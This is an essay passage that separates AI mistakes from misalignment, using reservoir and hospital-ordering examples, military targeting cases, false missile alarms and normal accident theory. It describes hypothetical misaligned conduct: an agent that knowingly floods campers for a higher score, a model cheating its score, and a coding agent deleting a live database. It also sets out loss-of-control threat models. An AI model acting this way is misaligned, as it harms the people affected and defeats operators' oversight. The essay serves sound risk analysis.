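One way to tell a mistake from misalignment is to ask whether the system would have acted differently if it had known the result. Suppose four AI agents each manage a reservoir, and one night each opens the floodgates, flooding a campsite downstream.

The ignorant agent could not have known about the campsite, which had opened that week. It would have waited if it had known, so its failure to wait was a mistake, and the remedy is to give it better information.

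The careless agent had access to a list of camping permits but did not open it. It too would have waited if it had known about the campers. But suppose it had known only that there was a 5% chance someone was camping there and that checking would take a minute. If it would still have skipped the check because its training rewarded speed, it gives people's safety less weight than its operators do, and telling it about this campsite would not change that.

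The third agent has a misgeneralized goal. In training, people downstream were in danger only when the reservoir rose above a red mark, so the agent learned to keep the water below the mark. Whether knowing the result would have changed its action depends on what that knowledge includes. A forecast that the campers would drown might have made no difference, because the agent's goal was only to keep the water below the mark. It might have waited if it had also known that its operators care about the mark only because it protects people. Under the definition in the 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization*, a wrong goal that a short reminder can correct is still a misgeneralized goal, even though the failure may look like a false belief about the agent's job.

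The fourth agent foresees that the campers will drown and knows that its operators would forbid it to open the gates. It opens them anyway because a lower water level earns a higher score. It would do the same again, and everyone would call it misaligned.

| Agent | Would it have acted differently? | Christiano's definition | Shah and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Yes | Aligned | Mistake |
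| Careless | Yes if it knew about the campers, perhaps not if it knew only the risk | Unclear | Unclear |
| Misgeneralized goal | Depends on what it is told | Unclear | Misalignment |
| Knows and does not care | No | Misaligned | Misalignment |

Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how words such as "motive" apply to an AI system, which is the difficulty in the two middle rows.

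The test can also mislead when its answer is clear. A "no" indicates misalignment only if the operators would have objected. If the dam had been about to burst above a town, a good operator who knew about the campers might have opened the gates too. A "yes" doesn't prove good motives either, because that depends on which part of the result would have changed the agent's decision. The fourth agent might have waited if it had known that investigators would trace the flood to it and shut it down.

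A harder case is a system that is wrong about what people want and cannot learn otherwise. A shopping assistant might infer its owner's wishes only from his behavior, assuming that people always do what they most want. Because he smokes, it keeps buying him cigarettes, and it gives no weight to his telling it that he is trying to quit. The assistant is trying to get him what he wants, but nothing he says can correct its belief about what that is, so the effect on him is the same as if its goal were to sell cigarettes.

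A developer could approximate this test by rerunning a session, such as the one that led to the PocketOS deletion, with the missing information added. The result is often a rate rather than a yes or no, because the missing information may explain only some of a system's harmful runs.

### What counts as an AI system's own goal

Specialists also disagree about where to draw the line between mistakes and misalignment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks in late 2025. The experts rated the risks in three rounds and saw one another's comments in between. The list included, as separate risks, AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" and "lack of capability or robustness".

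According to a summary given to participants, one expert held that harm comes from human values imprinted on a model, "not because AI has its own goals". Another expert thought this took the word "goal" too literally. In this expert's example, a coding agent deletes a table from a company's live database to complete a subtask on a checklist it has made, perhaps while moving the company to a different database language. The expert concluded that the subtask is "still an AI goal", and one that conflicts with a human goal.

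Agents work by setting themselves subtasks, so if every subtask counts as a goal, almost any harm an agent does is misalignment, even the hospital agent's six vaccine orders. But if AI systems have no goals at all, it is hard to describe a model that cheats to raise its score. The reservoir test suggests a position between these. The deletion is better described as a mistake if the coding agent would abandon the subtask on learning that the table held live data. An agent that would look for another way to delete the table has a goal in a stronger sense.

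The same expert imagined an AI system that creates a deadly virus while running laboratory experiments to solve a human problem, and counted this too as harm from the AI's own goal. Shah and colleagues classify a very similar case as a mistake, in which a system develops a dangerous form of life without understanding the danger. They classify sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, as misalignment. But another expert in the Delphi study, commenting on lack of robustness, gave sycophancy as an example of brittle behavior. The study's separate ratings for the two risks are hard to compare because the experts did not all sort the same cases in the same way.

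The label can also affect who is expected to act. One expert, commenting on lack of robustness, said the companies that deploy a system are primarily responsible for matching it to a suitable task, though developers should tell them what it can do. Another, commenting on conflicting goals, said governments and regulators should impose strong safety requirements on the most advanced models. If an agent deletes a database, its developer may prefer to call the deletion a mistake, because that puts more of the responsibility on the customer who gave the agent access.

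### Whether capability cures mistakes

The main objection to the third premise is that progress will solve the problem of mistakes anyway. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of ability or information, so they see making systems more capable as a large part of the solution. Many people are already working on that. A capable system can also check its plan before acting and fix some of its errors afterwards.

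This argument is persuasive for errors that come from a lack of skill and quickly become visible, but less so when the system cannot get the information it needs. Shah and colleagues note that medical staff often pass on essential facts in conversation, so a system that sees only the written records will not have them, however intelligent it is. A very capable system might suspect something was missing and ask, but only if the records gave it some reason to. Correcting an error also requires a sign that something has gone wrong. After the antibiotic purchase, the hospital's full shelves and the agent's high score gave no such sign.

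*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) provides the best evidence that reliability lags behind capability. It evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks, using twelve measures of reliability because a model's average success rate does not show how predictably it behaves. Over 24 months of rapid gains in capability, reliability improved only slightly. Models that had become substantially more accurate still gave different results on repeated runs, performed worse when someone rephrased a request, and often failed to predict when they were likely to succeed.

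The study appeared in February 2026, and developers have released much stronger models since. Some kinds of failure can also decline quickly, as reaching outside the sandbox did in Anthropic's newer models. Greater capability alone may do little to improve reliability, but training aimed at a particular failure can greatly reduce that failure. Developers have to know about a failure to train against it, and they are least likely to know about those that occur in situations they have not foreseen.

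Even if errors become much rarer, people may respond by giving the system harder and less familiar work. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding system whose developers become confident in it, give it more permissions and watch it less. That system has a wrong goal, but developers would treat a well-meaning one the same way. Suppose the hospital agent places 1,000 orders a month, gets one in 100 wrong, and does $200 of damage with each error, for a total of $2,000 a month. An improved version gets only one in 1,000 wrong, so a group of hospitals lets it place 20,000 larger orders a month. Each error now costs $1,000, and the monthly damage rises to $20,000.

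| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Orders per month | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Errors per month | 10 | 20 |
| Damage per error | $200 | $1,000 |
| Total damage per month | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Damage per order | $2 | $1 |

Although the agent's error rate has fallen tenfold, the total damage from its errors has risen tenfold. But the damage per order has halved, so the hospitals may be right to expand the agent's role. A growing total is a strong reason for concern only if some single errors are too large to repair, or if the new work is less familiar to the agent than the test cases. For example, if a tenth of the new orders are of an unfamiliar kind and the agent gets one in 50 of those wrong, its overall error rate will be almost three times what the hospitals expected.

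The stakes need not rise this way, since the hospitals could install the better version and keep the old limits on what it may buy without approval. The third premise is therefore partly a prediction about how people will use more reliable systems, and the reliability study does not test that prediction. Testing it would require tracking both a system's error rate in actual use and the largest action it may take without approval.

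## Whether such failures could be catastrophic

The hospital agent's worst mistake left two hospitals without an antibiotic. A catastrophe would be far larger, such as a war, or a breakdown of power and food supplies that a whole country struggles to repair. The argument that well-meant AI systems could cause one has four premises:

1. People will give flawed systems authority over matters that are hard to reverse.
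2. Crises will put those systems in novel situations.
3. Their failures will outrun correction.
4. Local failures will spread.

Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 24% chance. But the premises would need to hold for only one system in one crisis to result in a catastrophe.

### Authority over decisions people cannot undo

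War provides the clearest evidence that people will use AI in irreversible decisions. The US military's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers plan strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, ten times as many as was possible before. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior officials said the system helped identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons.

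Maven may also illustrate an incomplete specification. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. The systems don't address whether more strikes bring victory. The clinic's scheduling system had the same kind of gap, since it counted visits but didn't track what happened to patients afterwards.

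Even if Maven only advises and people make the decisions, authority can shift in practice while staying the same on paper. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it properly. An organization may also keep the power to switch a system off but have no acceptable way to work without it. Whether people still decide depends on how often those in charge could realistically say no.

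Bengio and colleagues write that how much harm an AI system could do depends partly on how critical the infrastructure around it is, what resources it can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. They are discussing AI that escapes human control, but these factors matter just as much when a system makes a mistake.

### Two false missile alarms

On October 5, 1960, a new American radar station at Thule, Greenland, signaled a massive Soviet missile attack, reportedly with 99.9% certainty. It had detected the moon rising over Norway. Its designers had not accounted for the radar beam being strong enough to bounce off the moon. The echoes took about two and a half seconds to return, far longer than an echo from a missile, but the system misread them as coming from objects much closer to Earth. At the air defense headquarters in Colorado, the deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where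 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack very unlikely. Engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from the moon.

Early on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command center near Moscow, reported the warnings as a false alarm. He later said that he had been only about 50% sure, and that he had doubted the warnings because a real attack would have begun with far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had detected no missiles.

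Neither system was AI in the modern sense, but both gave wrong warnings with high confidence in a situation their designers had not foreseen. In both cases the novelty came from unusual conditions in the sky, so the alarms don't directly show that crises produce novel situations. A better reason to expect crises to do so is that they are rare and change many things at once. The San Francisco blackout, for instance, combined dark signals, heavy traffic and a shortage of remote helpers. However, armies and emergency services rehearse for crises, and people watch their systems more closely during one.

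A false alarm is also more believable during a crisis. Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times as likely on a night with a real attack as on a night without one. If the chance of an attack tonight is one in a million, an alarm raises it to only about 0.1%. If tensions have already raised the chance to one in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to about 50%. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

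### What the human check contributed

Slemon and Petrov used facts that the warning systems lacked, such as Khrushchev's location and the likely size of a first strike, though they had no better view of the sky. They also had a few minutes to think, and neither system could launch missiles on its own.

A modern language model might well have learned that a first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and might reach Petrov's conclusion by the same reasoning. The cases are therefore better evidence for having a check that would not fail for the same reason as the system it is checking than for the claim that only a person could have caught the errors. The Soviet ground radar was useful because sunlight on clouds could not cause a false alarm in it.

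Petrov may also have mattered less than popular accounts suggest. His superiors could have checked the same ground radar and might have waited even if he had reported an attack. Reassuring stories about nuclear alarms are also easier to tell because no false alarm has yet started a nuclear war.

Human checks can fail badly. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending toward them.

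### The dispute over the Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike on a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab killed over 100 children, according to AP (2026). Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175 children and teachers. An initial internal inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. A US commander said the investigation was complex because the school was on an active Iranian missile base. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most accounts of the cause come from unnamed sources.

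The early accounts blamed people. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was probably a common wartime human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* made a similar case, noting that anyone who checked the target against old records would probably have seen no sign that part of the site was now civilian.

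Later reports described wider failures. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The targeting software contained such warnings. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its systems did not share data.

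In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Palantir's Maven AI system as a contributing cause of the strike, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The headline goes further than these reported findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

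The accounts agree most on the outdated record. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its intelligence. This resembles concept shift, in which the correct answer to the same input changes. Human approval adds little protection if the person approving a target relies on the same old record as the software.

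If officials did skip the warnings to save time, the strike is evidence that working at a fast pace can keep errors from being corrected. It is much weaker evidence that AI caused the error. The analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, so the military had plenty of time to correct the record before the war began. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. In the Minab case, analysts may also have needed a reason to question their own files.

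### Failures that move faster than people

People can correct a failure only if they can detect it, decide what to do and act before the harm becomes permanent. AI agents may shorten the time available. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer considers a proposal to make agents the first responders when an online service breaks down. He expects them to fix many problems, but he also expects that one day they will meet a fault too complex for them and make it worse by trying to repair it. The people who step in will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents changed, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

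This is a prediction, though it fits agents' tendency to improvise around obstacles. A company could reduce the danger by limiting agents to a few repair attempts and giving people a tested way to suspend them all.

Switching off a system may also come too late. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. Turning off the hospital agent after its antibiotic purchase would prevent another bad order, but it would not restock the wholesaler.

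The best-documented case of automated systems acting faster than people could respond is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. A joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, describes how a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-speed trading programs were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. These trades raised the volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster.

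The Dow Jones index fell about 600 points in five minutes, and at its lowest was down nearly 1,000 points for the day. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices began to recover, and within about 20 minutes most shares were back near where they had been. US authorities later accused a British trader of contributing to the crash with fake orders. Researchers still disagree about how much each cause mattered.

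The crash partly supports the argument, because a flawed rule helped turn one company's sale into a market-wide collapse before people could work out what was happening. But it also shows that correction can be automatic, since the five-second pause did not depend on anyone understanding the cause. Exchanges canceled the most extreme trades afterwards, though a missile strike could not be reversed in this way.

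### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is the classic account of how small failures spread. Its main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

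Perrow classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly they are coupled. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot immediately see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to pause.

| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
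| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

A university has many confusing interactions, but a mistake in one department rarely disrupts the others within the hour. At a nuclear plant, operators may not understand a failure until it is too late to stop it. Perrow called such accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they follow from the structure of the system.

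Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) apply normal accident theory to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They argue that giving AI a larger role in a system makes it harder to understand and so leads to more normal accidents. That seems likely when AI agents act on one another's output at high speed. But AI could also help operators diagnose a fault, and a company can loosen the coupling by adding delays, spare stock or a manual alternative.

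Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that some organizations run complex, tightly coupled systems for long periods with very few serious accidents. These high-reliability organizations, as the researchers called them, put safety first, keep backups, and train constantly through simulation. They also let the people closest to a problem make decisions, so even a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing.

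One of Perrow's main worries was that tight coupling requires central control while complex interactions require local judgment, and that no organization can fully provide both. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that high-reliability organizations come close by centralizing their goals and culture but not every decision.

They also describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two theories by applying them to different periods in an organization's life. High-reliability theory describes the years when the organization runs safely. That safety record can make people complacent, and their everyday practice slowly drifts away from the written procedures. The organization still works well until an emergency forces its parts to coordinate closely again and they can't, which is the kind of failure normal accident theory describes.

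Extra safeguards can also create new dangers. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied close calls with American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow than he had expected. As one such safeguard, the United States kept a bomber flying near Thule to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the radar there. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board.

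High reliability may be especially hard to achieve with AI. An aircraft carrier's crew learns over years how its equipment behaves, but a company may replace the model behind its agents every few months. Some of what the staff have learned can become outdated with each replacement.

### Leveson's systems approach

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that both sides of this debate confuse reliability with safety. Every part of a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still contribute to an accident. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its legs and software each worked as designed, but the software probably interpreted a brief signal from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still high above the ground.

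Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process, what information the controller receives, and how a wrong or badly timed action could arise. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to systems that contain AI. Its analysis covers a simple arrangement with one controller and leaves groups of interacting agents for later work.

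For the hospital, this approach would begin with a loss such as "a patient in the region goes without an essential drug". A map of the ordering process would show that no one was responsible for preventing this loss, since the agent tracked only the hospital's stock and the wholesaler filled any valid order. The easiest fix might be to have the wholesaler ration scarce drugs among its customers, which would work no matter how the agent behaved.

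### Many users of one flawed model

Driverless cars with the same software have the same blind spots, and such shared blind spots can extend much further when companies in different industries build on one language model. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents with the same underlying model or tools may fail together, though they note that evidence from deployed systems is limited.

Shared flaws matter partly because people rely on neighbors for help. Suppose a region has ten hospitals and can cope with up to two of their ordering systems failing in the same week. Each system has a 1% chance of failing that week. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more fail and overwhelm the region is about 1 in 8,800. If all ten use the same model and any failure hits all of them at once, the chance is 1 in 100, almost 90 times as high, even though each system is as reliable as before.

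Ordinary software has already failed in this way. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

Sharing a model also has advantages, since one developer can correct the flaw for everyone and a widely used model gets more testing than ten obscure ones. A region might get much of this benefit and still avoid the worst risk by keeping a few hospitals on a different system. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that safeguards that look separate may depend on the same communications or infrastructure. Two different models in the same data center would both stop if it lost power.

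### The case against catastrophe

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions will slow the use of AI where errors would do the most harm. A new ability may appear suddenly in a laboratory, but organizations take years to change how they work, and law, liability and professional caution slow them further, which leaves time to find flaws. They also favor resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over trying to prevent every failure inside the model.

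Driverless cars fit this account fairly well. Waymo expanded city by city under permits, and Cruise lost its permits after one serious accident. AI use also varies widely by sector. Bengio and colleagues cite US figures ranging from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

But institutions do not always wait. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when outside researchers tested it at one hospital system. In 2021 they reported that it had missed two-thirds of the cases. Maven's tenfold increase in targets is a more serious exception. In the military, secrecy and fear of the enemy weaken the legal and commercial pressures that slow adoption elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is therefore least reassuring about military systems, whose mistakes could be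 the most deadly.

Small accidents can also serve as warnings. Engineers fixed the moon problem after Thule, and regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares after the Flash Crash. But a fix for one cause may not help with the next. American warning centers had another false alarm in 1979, when data from a training exercise appeared on live screens, and more in 1980, when a computer chip failed. The general habit of checking an alarm against other evidence helped each time. Accidents are therefore most useful as warnings when people learn more from them than how to prevent the same accident.

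A further objection is that errors that serve no common goal do not build on one another. A system with a harmful goal can keep pursuing it after every setback, but nothing coordinates a collection of mistakes. Suppose 10,000 agents each make an independent pricing error of $100, equally likely to be too high or too low. Most of the errors cancel, leaving a net error of typically about $10,000. If all the agents erred in the same direction, the net error would be $1 million.

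This is a good reason to worry less about scattered lapses, but it has limits. Agents that share a flaw will tend to err in the same direction. Some harms don't cancel, because giving one patient too little medicine does not make up for giving another too much. People can also keep a harm going when the system lacks the persistence to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki note that one AI action may start a process that continues without further AI involvement. If a false missile alarm started a war, governments pursuing their own goals would continue it.

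A system that fails by mistake has no reason to hide the error or resist correction, so a catastrophe would be most likely if the harm happened too fast to stop or too gradually for anyone to notice.

### Harm that accumulates

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive AI catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one. An accumulative catastrophe can result from failures that are each small. As Barrett and colleagues summarize it, threats and vulnerabilities caused by AI build up until some event triggers a loss of control.

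Suppose a region's hospitals hold 30 days' supply of essential drugs. The AI agents that order the drugs are scored on how much they reduce storage costs, and each year they find a safe-looking way to hold one day's less stock. After 20 years, the hospitals have ten days' supply. If a factory fire then stops deliveries for two weeks, they run out four days before deliveries resume. With their original stock, they would have had 16 days' supply left.

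Minor shortages would give little warning, because the remaining stock would cover them until a major one occurred. Standard performance measures would even show the system improving. The staff might also have forgotten how to order drugs without the agents, which would slow recovery.

The main reply is that a gradual process gives people more time to intervene. An inspector who counted the stock every year would see it shrinking, and the hospitals could set a minimum. Gradual losses are therefore most dangerous when nobody measures them, as may be the case with skills and trust. Kasirzadeh explains how such a catastrophe could happen but does not establish how likely it is.

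### What two assessments from 2026 conclude

Sienicki and Sienicki's October 2026 analysis concludes that accidents are one possible route to severe harm from AI. But it separates a catastrophe from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The relationship is

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

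Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes if a catastrophe occurs. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% and Q were 98%, the first term would be 0.1%. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate these probabilities, and they acknowledge that their paper does not validate a complete chain of events from an AI failure to a permanent outcome. Their analysis gives reasons to study the risk but does not measure its size.

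They also prove that a flaw in a system's objective does limited harm if it is small for every plan. Suppose people would rate every possible plan from 0 to 100, and the objective differs from their rating by at most 3 points for any plan. Then the plan that scores highest on the objective can be at most 6 points worse than the best one, because the objective might overrate the chosen plan by 3 points and underrate the best plan by 3. The hospital agent's objective didn't meet this condition, because although it was nearly right for ordinary orders, it was badly wrong for a plan to buy the last of a scarce drug.

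Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that no combination of methods ensures the high reliability that critical uses require. The harms from unreliable AI that they document, including medical misdiagnoses, errors in legal briefs and financial losses, fall well short of catastrophe. They discuss human extinction only in connection with loss of control, which would require AI systems able and inclined to undermine oversight, in a setting that let them do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. AI agents have become considerably more capable since the report and can work unsupervised for longer, so there are probably more opportunities for a serious mistake than the documented harms suggest.
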